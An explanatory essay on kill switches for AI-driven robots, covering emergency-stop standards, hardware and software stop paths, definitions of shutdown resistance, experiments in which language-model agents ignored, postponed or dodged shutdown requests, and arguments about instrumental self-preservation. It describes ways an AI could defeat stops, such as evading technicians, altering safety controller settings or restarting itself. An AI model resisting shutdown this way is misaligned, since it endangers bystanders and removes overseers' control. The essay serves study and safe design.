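# Kill switches for physical AI systems that resist shutdown

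## How kill switches work on machines run by AI

A kill switch is any means of stopping a machine other than those needed for its ordinary operation. Lathes, escalators, petrol pumps and lawnmowers all have one, most often a red button, a cord or a lever that springs back when the user lets go. A lathe cannot interfere with its own red button, so the engineers who design these switches have mostly worried about broken wires, worn contacts and people who cannot reach the button in time.

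Physical AI, or embodied AI, refers to AI systems that act on the world through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. These machines choose many of their own actions, and a stop command may have to pass through the same computers and programs that choose those actions. Whether a kill switch works therefore depends first on where in the machine it acts.

### The layers of a robot

For decades, industrial robots repeated a fixed program inside a cage. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, contrasts them with the robots now entering hospitals and homes. These newer robots run on foundation models, the large neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When someone asks such a robot to clean up a kitchen spill, the model interprets the room, infers what the person wants and plans the task on the spot.

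The AI model is the top layer. It sets goals, such as "go to aisle 14 and photograph the gauge", and may run on the robot itself, on a server in the building or in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away. Below it, motion control software on the robot's own computers turns each goal into footsteps and joint movements, and corrects them many times a second to keep the body upright. Electronic units called motor drives then feed each motor the current it needs to produce the force set by the controller. The battery is the bottom layer. A stop can interrupt either the commands passing down through these layers or the energy flowing up from the battery through the drives to the motors.

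An imaginary four-legged inspection robot, built from ordinary parts, weighs 50 kg and patrols a warehouse. ANYbotics' *ANYmal Technical Specifications*, a 2022 data sheet from the Swiss manufacturer, describes a real legged inspection robot of the same weight. It walks at up to 1.3 metres per second. Two onboard computers handle mission control, mapping, path planning and movement, and a swappable 5.5 kg battery lasts 90 to 120 minutes. The warehouse robot has all of this, plus a large AI model on a distant server that decides what it should do next.

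### Stopping a motor

The emergency stop is the standardised version of the kill switch. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines it as a function, triggered by a single human action, that is meant to avert or reduce danger to people, the machine or work in progress. It must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. Once activated, the stop holds until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. The designer must also ensure that nobody has to consider the consequences before using it. ISO intends the emergency stop to complement guards and other safeguards, not to replace them.

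"Stop" can still mean several things. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt under power and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

In a category 0 stop, the warehouse robot's legs go limp and its body drops. In a category 1 stop, it sits down before its motors lose power. In a category 2 stop, it stands still with its motors holding it up. According to ISO, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, chosen through a risk assessment. Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies because the motors stay powered, so whatever was commanding them can do so again.

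The simplest way to keep a motor from moving is to disconnect its energy supply, as DGUV, the German statutory accident insurer, notes in its report on drive controls. Modern drives can do this without a large mechanical switch. Pilz's *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2* matches each stop category to a function inside the drive, with safe torque off for category 0.

Safe torque off blocks the electrical pulses that a motor's drive needs to produce turning force. The motors in most robots' joints turn only while the drive switches current through their windings in the right sequence, which it does by sending rapid pulses to a set of power transistors. SEW-EURODRIVE's *STO safety concept* describes the shutdown sequence for one industrial drive. A person presses an emergency stop button, which latches. A safety controller or safety relay outside the drive then switches off a 24-volt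 signal. Inside the drive, two hardware channels that check for faults respond to the loss of that signal by blocking the pulses. The motor then produces no turning force, even if the control software keeps commanding full speed. Because losing the signal triggers the stop, a severed wire also cuts off the turning force.

The safety controller in the middle of this chain is a separate, simple computer or circuit whose only function is to bring the machine to a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anyone. Because the controller has only a few inputs and fixed rules, engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a motion planner, let alone a neural network with billions of parameters.

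Safe torque off applies no braking, and SEW-EURODRIVE's *STO* classes it as an uncontrolled stop. A spinning motor coasts, and a leg that was carrying weight gives way. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) describes the emergency stop on Spot, a four-legged robot that weighs about 40 kg with its arm attached. The stop is category 0, with a maximum response time of 200 milliseconds, during which the warehouse robot at full speed would travel 26 centimetres. Spot's body then sinks and its arm collapses, so according to the manual, operators should keep at least 1.2 metres clear in front and behind and 2 metres to each side. On stairs or a slope, the robot may tip over. For tall machines such as humanoids, the fall can be more dangerous than the movement that the stop ended.

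All these stops require someone to act. A keep-alive signal instead stops the machine when the signal ceases. The dead man's handle on a train, which the driver has to hold down, works the same way. On Spot, programs outside the robot must check in at set intervals. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains that the robot sends each program a number and that the program must return its complement, the same number with every binary digit flipped. A wrong answer does not reset the timer, and when the timer runs out, the robot cuts motor power. The exchange proves that a live program is answering, but not that a person is watching, because a program can flip the digits without human input.

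A keep-alive gives less protection the longer it waits to act. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* gives an example in which the robot logs an event after 10 seconds without a check-in, starts walking back the way it came after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. With those timings, the warehouse robot could travel almost 20 metres before turning round. The check-in that Spot verifies in firmware, the low-level code built into its hardware, can have a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. A timeout that long would make it almost useless as a stop.

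The source of the signal matters just as much. Husarion, a maker of mobile robots, fits one model with a separate emergency unit that halts the motor drivers as soon as the robot's built-in computer stops sending a signal. This is a good defence against a crashed computer, but it does nothing when the computer is running perfectly and doing the wrong thing, because the signal keeps coming.

### Four ways to stop one robot

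Suppose the warehouse has four ways of stopping its robot, one for each layer.

| Path | What a person does | Where it acts | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Asks the AI model, by voice or in writing, to stop | Planning model | Whatever the model decides |
| (b) | Presses a button that the robot's own software reads | Motion controller | Sits down, then switches off its motors |
| (c) | Presses a wireless stop whose receiver feeds a safety controller | Motor drives | Loses all torque and drops |
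| (d) | Disconnects the battery | Energy supply | Drops, with every onboard computer dead |

Path (a) works only if nearly every part of the system works. The microphone or the network has to carry the words, the server has to be up, the model has to understand the request and act on it, and the motion controller has to carry out the resulting command. The AI can defeat this switch without tampering with it, simply by not acting on the request. Most failures would be accidental, such as a dropped connection or a misheard word, but a model's compliance can also depend on how a request is phrased. When Barez and colleagues tested AI-controlled robots, the models refused plainly malicious commands but went along with similar ones presented as film dialogue. Those commands were requests to do harm, not requests to stop, so the result is little evidence of how often a model would ignore "stop".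 It does show that a rule the model applies to itself is a weak safeguard. Path (a) also does not meet the definition of an emergency stop, because a request that the model weighs does not override anything.

In path (b), the stop does not depend on the model, at least in principle. Pressing the button changes a value in the robot's computer, and a program detects the change, seats the robot and switches off the motors. ANYmal has a similar protective stop on the operator's screen. This kind of stop depends on the computer, its operating system, the program that monitors the button and, for an on-screen button, the network. The AI can affect any of these if it has access. A model that can install software on the robot, change settings or send its own movement commands can disable or interfere with the monitoring program, perhaps as a side effect of another task. Spot's timed keep-alive rules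 also run on this layer. Programs with access may add or remove them at any time, according to Boston Dynamics, and the robot will run without any. Path (b) does offer the gentlest reliable landing of the four, because software can control how the robot sits down.

Path (c) bypasses the software. Spot's wiring is a good example. Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface* describes a loop through the robot's attachment connector that keeps motor power on only while pins 6 and 19 are electrically connected. If the loop opens, the robot disables its motors at once, and if it was standing, it falls. A wireless receiver and a safety controller can hold such a loop closed and open it when someone presses the remote. This works only if the remote's battery is charged, the radio signal gets through, and the receiver, safety controller and drives all work. Nothing the AI model sends to the motion controller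 can close the loop again.

That leaves the AI fewer ways to interfere with the stop, but some remain. If the safety controller accepts new settings over the robot's internal network, software can still change how it behaves. Husarion's emergency unit has a physical switch on the robot that determines whether software commands can change the state of the stop. The robot can also walk behind steel racking, where the radio signal may not reach it. Whether it then stops depends on whether it is designed to halt or continue when it loses the signal. The drawback of halting is that accidental link failures also stop the robot.

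Path (d), removing the battery by hand, depends least on the electronics. It requires only a working latch and someone to open it, and once the battery is out no command can move the legs. But that person has to reach the robot, which weighs 50 kg and can move at 1.3 metres per second, about as fast as an adult walks. The robot may also move away from a technician without any goal of avoiding shutdown. ANYbotics describes an obstacle-avoidance mode in which the robot plans a new route around whatever blocks its path, and that software treats a technician who steps into the aisle to grab the battery as an obstacle.

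Each layer down gives the AI less to interfere with but makes the stop rougher, so designers usually fit more than one. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company rules, requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Spot has both software and hardware stops, and Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* notes that any one of them, when active, keeps the motors from powering on.

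A button's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it cuts the power. On a legged robot from the South Korean firm Rainbow Robotics, the red push button on the rear puts the joints into a state of high damping without cutting the power, according to the company's *Emergency Stop Procedures*. The joints then resist being pushed and ignore commands, so that the robot may settle to the floor. The "Emergency" button in the app cuts power to all the motors, though a bystander would probably expect the red button to do that.

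### Two meanings of "AI kill switch"

Public debate about AI kill switches tends to treat these layers as one. *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article in Scientific American, quotes two researchers who seem to contradict each other. Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", since one can unplug a cable. Mark Nitzberg, director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, calls a kill switch for AI "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

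Vermeer and Nitzberg are talking about different switches. Vermeer is confident about disconnecting particular servers, but only where the defenders know which servers to disconnect. He calls doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. Nitzberg doesn't object to switches on machines, and says that in a factory one big switch shuts everything off. He sees no counterpart for AI, whose models can run on many computers in many places. The two men would probably agree about both the local switch and the global one.

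The warehouse robot fits both descriptions, because its body is a factory machine and its model is a program in a data centre. Paths (c) and (d) are local cutoffs in Vermeer's sense, although here the cutoff moves with the robot. Pulling the battery stops the body but leaves the model running, possibly controlling a dozen other robots. If someone unplugs the server instead, the model stops, but the body may carry on with its last instruction. Boston Dynamics advises developers to send Spot commands that expire quickly and to keep resending them, so that the robot halts if the program controlling it fails.

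Nitzberg proposes a keep-alive signal for data centres, in which each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This might one day make a kill switch for AI models practical, if governments and chip makers could agree on who sends the message. It would do little to protect a person standing in the aisle, because the warehouse robot can walk 78 metres in a minute.

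## What counts as resisting shutdown

Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that makes a legitimate shutdown less likely, later or less complete. A warehouse robot would be resisting if it kept out of a technician's reach, carried on walking after an order to stop, or restarted itself an hour after being shut down. Researchers have mostly defined the desired response to shutdown instead, which makes resistance any behaviour that falls short of it.

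### Three definitions

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it, and they set four conditions for corrigibility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, narrows the question to a shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the problem is as hard as others claim and limits the shutdown requirement to specified circumstances.

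| | Soares and colleagues | Thornley | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people want it off | Tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off | Shuts down when someone presses the button | Shuts down on request in circumstances C |
| Before that | Does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | Does not try to prevent or cause the press | Does not try to prevent requests in circumstances C |
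| If a safety measure breaks | Tends to repair it, or at least reports it | No condition | No condition |
| If it changes itself or builds new systems | Preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it | No condition | No condition |
| The rest of the time | No condition | Pursues its goals competently | Pursues its goals competently |

Thornley asks for competence because developers might otherwise choose agents that are useful but hard to stop. Leaving out repair makes a practical difference. Suppose the receiver for the warehouse robot's wireless stop fails, and the robot's diagnostics register the fault, but the robot keeps patrolling without reporting it. The robot isn't corrigible, but it has done nothing to prevent anyone from pressing the stop button, so Thornley and Thorstad would not object. It would be odd to call the robot's failure to report the fault resistance, but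 a technician still couldn't stop the robot with the remote.

Thornley's rule bans an agent from causing a press of its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues included the same ban in a separate list of requirements for a shutdown button, because an agent that gains from being switched off might deliberately do harm to get someone to press it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI with the goal of being switched off, and argue that the manipulation problem is not so serious. Thorstad drops the ban, since an agent heading for catastrophe arguably should encourage people to stop it. Taken literally, Thornley's rule would forbid a warehouse robot that detects an overheating battery from asking a technician to switch it off. A better rule would forbid the robot from creating a reason to be switched off, while still letting it report one that already exists.

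Thorstad's other changes need more care in a physical machine. Replacing the button with a request makes shutdown depend on the model's cooperation, which is also the weakness of path (a). In Thorstad's main version, the circumstances C are those in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe, and people may not be able to recognise them at the time. A warehouse would need a different C, and if the AI model judged whether C applied, the robot would stop only when the model agreed that it should.

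### What resistance is not

A robot with a dead receiver fails to stop, but its behaviour doesn't depend on the stop, and a new receiver solves the problem. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) similarly contrasts a train, which resists stopping only through its momentum, with a sufficiently capable AI agent, which can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it.

With language models, malfunction can be harder to recognise. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of AI agents' software work and asked models to respond. Some of the failures look more like misunderstandings than resistance. Some models treated a warning that the computing budget was nearly used up as a reason to hurry, although the message told them to stop at once. Others agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing, which accounted for almost a fifth of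 the failures in one dataset.

A robot may also have an excuse for continuing if its instructions conflict. If the shift manager tells it to finish the aisle whatever happens and a cleaner then tells it to stop, a robot that continues is still obeying the manager. Thorstad makes this point about an experiment in which models bypassed a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. They had been told to finish, and had no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt the work. Conflicting instructions are no longer an excuse once someone with authority has made clear that the stop takes precedence. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, some models checked the signature on a request, received confirmation that it came from the trusted operator, and still carried on.

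When an outsider hijacks a machine, that person is resisting shutdown and using the machine as a tool. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and Perez points out that managers and engineers were behind the scheme, not the cars. Similarly, if an attacker reprograms the warehouse robot to ignore its remote, the attacker is the one resisting. The danger to bystanders is just as great, but the remedy is better security, since retraining the model would not help.

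Finally, a machine may need time to shut down safely. The warehouse robot needs a moment to sit down in a category 1 stop, and that is not resistance. Biyani and colleagues counted every postponement of a genuine request as non-compliance, which is too strict for a machine that can fall on someone. A delay is justified if the people responsible set the delay in advance and it ends in a stop without further agreement from the AI.

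### Before, at and after the press

Most ways of resisting shutdown happen before anyone presses a button. Soares and colleagues list disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, manipulating the programmers and building new agents that have no button. Thornley adds promises, threats and cutting off people's access to the power source. The warehouse robot could avoid the technician, falsely report that all is well, or change the settings of a safety controller that accepts commands over the network. It could also argue against being shut down. Persuasion is harder to classify as resistance, because an operator needs to hear a true warning that someone is standing underneath a load. Soares and colleagues forbid manipulation and deception, which leaves room for honest objections.

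Once an operator presses the kill switch, resistance means any failure to comply, whether the machine refuses, postpones or carries on. In most failures on the two coding benchmarks that Biyani and colleagues used, the model issued its next working command without acknowledging the shutdown request. A monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed these failures. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test would score an agent as fully compliant if it talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown.

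A machine can resist shutdown after its stop button is pressed by restarting or continuing elsewhere. A robot that halts promptly but then resets its own emergency stop has resisted. Thornley mentions agents that copy themselves to new servers, but his formal model leaves out what happens after the button is pressed, because the agent shuts down immediately when the button is down. The condition that Soares and colleagues place on new systems covers more of these cases.

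When a model continues elsewhere, whether the shutdown is complete depends on what the person meant to stop. Suppose a technician pulls a warehouse robot's battery and the AI model, still running in its data centre, sends a second robot to finish the patrol. This is ordinary scheduling if the technician wanted to repair the first robot, but the shutdown is incomplete if the technician wanted the patrol to end because people were in the aisle. A stop order therefore has to specify whether it covers one robot, a task or every machine under the model's control.

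### Four hard cases

A patrol robot's route takes it behind steel racking, where the remote stop button is unreliable. To judge whether this counts as resistance, we can use a pattern described by Soares and colleagues, in which an agent chooses an action that serves its ordinary goal less well than an available alternative but makes someone less likely to press the button. Suppose a round past the technician's desk takes 40 minutes and ends in a manual stop one time in 20, while the round behind the racking takes 45 minutes and ends in a stop one time in 100. A robot that chooses the longer round loses five minutes and gains only a lower chance of being stopped. If the round behind the racking were also shorter, the robot's ordinary goal would be enough to explain the choice.

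Soares and colleagues warn that the pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent might innocently spend extra effort ensuring that a new system obeys stop commands, which reassures its programmers and makes them less likely to press the button. A resisting robot might also find a way to resist that takes no extra effort. A more direct check is to move the desk. If the route shifts to avoid it and nothing else in the warehouse has changed, the prospect of being stopped probably explains the shift.

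**Suppose a surgical robot is told to stop mid-suture.** Finishing the stitch may be safer than freezing with the needle in the tissue. Under a strict reading of Thornley's definition, even a few seconds' delay is a failure, whereas Thorstad's allows a designer to leave the middle of a stitch out of C. But the exception has to be narrow. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that controls heavy machinery on a building site. If it lets go of the controls at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first dismantles everything it has begun, parts of it must stay active for hours or days. The surgical robot has complied if it finishes the current stitch and stops, but not if it starts another, however good its reasons.

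If a rescue robot is holding a load above a person, cutting the power would drop the load, so the safe state is to stand still with the motors on. A robot that stands still has complied, even though an observer who checked only whether the power was off would record a failure. It would be resisting if it kept moving with the load. It might also be resisting if it tended to lift loads over people whenever someone reached for the stop button, because that would make shutting it down too dangerous.

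A thief steals the warehouse robot and tells it to ignore its owner, and the robot obeys. Whether the robot is resisting shutdown depends on whose commands count, and none of the three definitions settles this. Soares and colleagues refer to "the programmers", who may not work at the warehouse. Thornley assumes that all humans want the same things and admits that this is false. Thorstad doesn't specify who may make the request.

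The thief might also tell the robot to stop. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. When Biyani and colleagues planted forged shutdown requests in files that models read during their work, they counted stopping as a failure, and one model stopped 26 times out of 32. Ignoring an unauthorised stop message is therefore good behaviour. A red button, however, has to work for anyone within reach, including thieves, because a machine that first checks who is pressing it may crush somebody in the meantime, which is much worse than letting a thief stop it.

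### Does intent matter?

One argument for looking only at effects is that a robot with no motive hurts the person in the aisle just as badly as a robot with one. Motives are also hard to establish. Biyani and colleagues used a separate model to label the reasons that agents gave for not stopping, but caution that these labels do not establish the underlying motivation. Resistance does not require anything like a wish to survive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces it to persistence, the trait that makes an agent useful on long projects. An agent that is too persistent treats an order to shut down as one more obstacle, much as the warehouse robot's navigation software treats a technician.

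But a definition based only on effects is too broad. It would count steel racking and a flat battery in the remote, which also make a shutdown less likely. It also misses failed attempts. As Perez notes, a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it. If the model issues a command to disable the safety controller and the program lacks permission to carry it out, the stop still works, so the attempt would not count as resistance. The owner would still want to know about it, because a system that tries to resist, unlike a broken wire, may look for another way. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, since it may eventually find a way around its restraints.

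Much of the disagreement goes away if "intent" is defined as something observable. Thornley suggests that anyone who objects to talk of machines wanting things can read it as "acts like it wants". On that reading, the AI resists intentionally if its behaviour changes depending on how likely it is to be stopped, which engineers can test by moving the button. They can judge whether a switch is good enough from the effect alone, but they need the evidence of intent to decide whether to repair the switch or distrust the model.

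### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known story of a machine attacking its means of control comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was ...* quotes the society's report of the talk. Hamilton said that in a simulation, a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on whether to strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator for withholding permission. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

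The story spread widely, and on 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still called it "a plausible outcome". The Air Force denied having run any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) reports no evidence that the events took place as described and gives no details of where the thought experiment came from.

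The story has some value as an illustration. The drone is only protecting its score and has no interest in its own survival. The story also fits an objection Soares and colleagues had raised in 2015, that penalising particular kinds of interference leaves the incentive in place, and the agent searches for a method the penalty doesn't cover. Strictly, the operator was vetoing a strike rather than shutting the drone down, so the attack was resistance to correction in Soares and colleagues' broad sense but falls outside Thornley's definition.

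The scenario provides almost no evidence about real drones. Its inventor made the drone's choices, not a trained system, so it can't show how often a real system would behave this way, or whether one would at all. The design is also peculiar. The War Zone asked how a drone that needed human approval to strike could attack without it, and why the designers would deduct points for hitting friendly forces instead of blocking such attacks entirely. If the drone had needed an explicit "go" for every shot, destroying the tower would have left it unable to fire at anything. The story works only if the designers let the drone treat silence as permission, the opposite of how a keep-alive signal works.

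## Why a machine might resist, and whether it can be built not to

In the general argument for shutdown resistance, a machine needs only a goal that it cannot pursue once it is off. Like Hamilton's drone, it does not need malice or a fear of death.

### The instrumental argument

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot picks whichever action leads to the most wins, and it can't win games while unplugged, so it will try to stay plugged in. This weakens the assurance roboticists often give nervous onlookers that they can always unplug a robot. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California,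 Berkeley, makes the same point about a robot sent out for coffee, in a line Thornley quotes: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Applied to shutdown, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

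1. For a wide range of goals, a machine is more likely to achieve its goal if it stays on.
2. A capable machine tends to do whatever makes achieving its goal more likely.
3. So a capable machine with almost any goal will tend to avoid being shut down.

The first premise applies only to a machine whose goal extends into the future. A robot that only has to photograph the gauge in front of it gains little from another hour of operation. Bostrom adds that software able to switch bodies may have little reason to preserve any particular one. The model that runs the warehouse robot from a data centre loses almost nothing when a technician pulls the robot's battery, if a second robot can finish the patrol. The model would lose more if the technician changed its goal, and Bostrom considers keeping one's goals to be, in a sense, more fundamental than surviving.

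The second premise holds only for a machine that has information about its off switch and can affect whether people use it. Thornley's counterexample is MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which has no information that people could shut it down and no means of stopping them. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return, for example, helps people with most of their other aims, but nobody has a drive to do it.

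Some arithmetic shows how strong the motive can be. Suppose the warehouse robot's only goal is to photograph 100 gauges, and there is a 0.3 chance that a technician will stop it before it starts. If it does nothing to prevent this, its expected total is 0.7 × 100 = 70 photographs. If it instead takes a detour that removes any chance of being stopped by keeping it away from the technician, but means taking *c* fewer photographs, its total is 100 − *c*, which is more than 70 whenever *c* is below 30. Even if the detour only cuts the chance of a stop to 0.1, the expected total is 0.9 × (100 − *c*), which is still more than 70 as long as *c* is below about 22.

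If the detour meant losing 40 photographs, the robot would accept the risk of being stopped instead. Engineers can therefore weaken the motive without changing the AI, by making the stop harder to interfere with. But the motive also grows with the chance of shutdown, so it is strongest when someone is trying to stop the robot. Once the technician is walking over with a hand out and the chance has risen to 0.95, the same robot would give up almost 95 photographs to get away.

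### Thornley's theorems

That example assumes a robot that counts photographs and multiplies by probabilities. Thornley proves that much weaker assumptions lead to the same behaviour. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only how likely the press is. Thornley assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
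- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
- It does not mind having tampered with the button, and cares only about what follows.

Under these assumptions, an agent that cares whether the button is pressed will reliably try to cause or prevent a press, depending on which it prefers. Looking one step ahead, the agent faces the same two possible outcomes whatever it does, and its choice changes only their odds, so it picks the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

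The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley's second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build if it also has to be useful. For example, an agent's job might be to discover facts, and it might find anything from zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it can also compare any two runs, either preferring one or ranking them equally, then it can rank each short run equally with at most one long run. It must therefore have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one.

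Thornley's third theorem shows that a sufficiently patient agent will interfere with its shutdown button even if it has to give something up to do so. If the fact-finder is patient enough to pass up 50 facts now in order to find 101 at the next step, it will also pass up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up, and a robot that works through long tasks has to be patient.

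The last of the six assumptions looks easiest to break, since developers could train a robot to dislike tampering. Thornley thinks this can be only part of the solution. A robot punished for blocking the button might learn only not to block it itself, and still set up a decoy button or get another robot to do the blocking. Even a general dislike of tampering might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. Developers should surely train the dislike anyway, but they have no good way to check how far it extends.

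### Objections to the argument

Thorstad disputes the conclusions that people draw from Thornley's proof, not the proof itself. One objection is that the instrumental argument treats an agent as having a single goal. Staying on may help a robot photograph gauges, but the robot may also care about people's safety or about doing what they ask, and staying on can conflict with both. Predicting what such a robot will do requires knowing its goals and how much weight it gives each one. In the example above, respect for the technician's wishes would have to be worth at least 30 photographs to cancel the motive for a free detour, and at least 95 once the technician was on the way. Giving the technician's wishes that much weight isn't absurd, but someone has to build it into the robot.

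Thorstad also points out that those who use the argument to predict an existential catastrophe need a much stronger conclusion. They have to show that agents will resist shutdown even when carrying on would lead to catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would ruin most goals that have anything to do with people. This is a fair objection to the larger claim, but a warehouse robot that resists a technician's attempt to shut it down is still a problem, even if it would stop to prevent a catastrophe.

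The most damaging objection to Thornley's argument is that a request to shut down can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but when told to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. Similarly, a robot might prefer to stay on, other things being equal, but prefer to shut down once someone has asked. A request can also give the robot evidence that continuing is dangerous. Suppose the warehouse robot counts an injury as equal to losing 1,000 photographs and estimates a 1 per cent chance of injuring someone on this patrol. The patrol is then worth 100 − 10 = 90 photographs. If a shouted "stop" raises that estimate to 15 per cent, the patrol is worth 100 − 150 = −50, so the robot does better by stopping.

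Shouting a warning works only if the robot gives weight to injuries or to being asked. A robot that gives weight only to photographs learns from the shout that someone is about to press the button, so it has more reason to run. Thornley argues that it is hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad agrees, but says that such imperfect agents are still far from being so indifferent to people that they cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which isn't perfectly obedient but won't eat him. However, a robot needs to put only slightly too much weight on finishing its round to resist shutdown, which is a much smaller failure than the one Thorstad describes.

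Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, starts from the fact that training rewards an agent only in the situations it meets, so many sets of values would fit its training equally well. They assume that the agent is equally likely to end up with any of these sets. They describe a new situation in which each set of values that favours shutdown can be turned into others that favour staying on, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. If there are many such states, most of the possible agents avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained models carry lessons over to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues similarly against related theorems by Alexander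 Turner and colleagues, on the grounds that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values reveals little about what it will actually do.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from the first premise, because something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much effort and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first.

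Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. In any one-off choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either, even when one of them keeps it alive. Over a series of choices, it is somewhat more likely to take paths that offer more choices later, but this is not a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. It will probably play, because roulette leads to more choices.

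The best reply to Gallow is that developers don't give robots random desires. They train a robot for particular tasks, almost all of which require it to be on. Gallow mentions that such training would probably produce a desire to do the task, but sets this aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. It matters a great deal for a real robot, because a buyer can partly infer the robot's goals from the job it is meant to do. Thornley's third theorem, though not written as a reply, also suggests that the drawbacks of resisting shutdown do deter an agent, but that a patient agent will accept quite large ones. Gallow does find one bias that supports the original worry. In many decisions, an agent with random desires is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, so it may be unwilling to let people shut it down in order to alter it. A robot might therefore resist a technician who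 wants to retrain its model more than one who wants to change its battery.

The instrumental argument gives a good reason to expect resistance from a robot that is trained hard to finish tasks and has no other goal that would make it stop, but it does not show that every capable robot will resist. Several groups of researchers have tried to design agents without a motive to resist.

### Indifference to the button

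In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The guard offers little protection, because the AI has a strong incentive to take control of the detonator or the guard before defecting. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed.

Soares and colleagues worked this out for a shutdown button. The agent gets one score for doing its job if nobody presses the button, and another for shutting down if somebody does. The size of the second score determines whether the agent tries to prevent a press, cause one, or do neither. In the table, the warehouse robot scores 100 for a full patrol, and the chance of a press is 0.3 if the robot doesn't interfere. It can make a press either impossible or certain, but doing either lowers its score by 10.

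| Score for shutting down after a press | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 90 | −10 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 200 | 130 | 90 | 190 |

A robot that expects a score of 100 from carrying on will prevent a press of the button if being stopped scores 0, and cause one if it scores 200. If being stopped also scores 100, the robot has nothing to gain from changing the odds of a press. Since the robot's prospects change from moment to moment, the compensation for being stopped has to change with them. The LessWrong article *Utility indifference* describes one version, which adds the best score the agent could expect with the button unpressed and subtracts the best it could expect with the button pressed. According to the article, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein showed that this version is probably flawed.

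Even a compensation scheme that worked as intended would have awkward effects on a physical machine. If the robot loses nothing when someone presses the button, it will plan as though nobody ever will. It might climb a staircase to save a minute, although a category 0 stop there would make it fall, because it ignores the chance of a stop when choosing a route.

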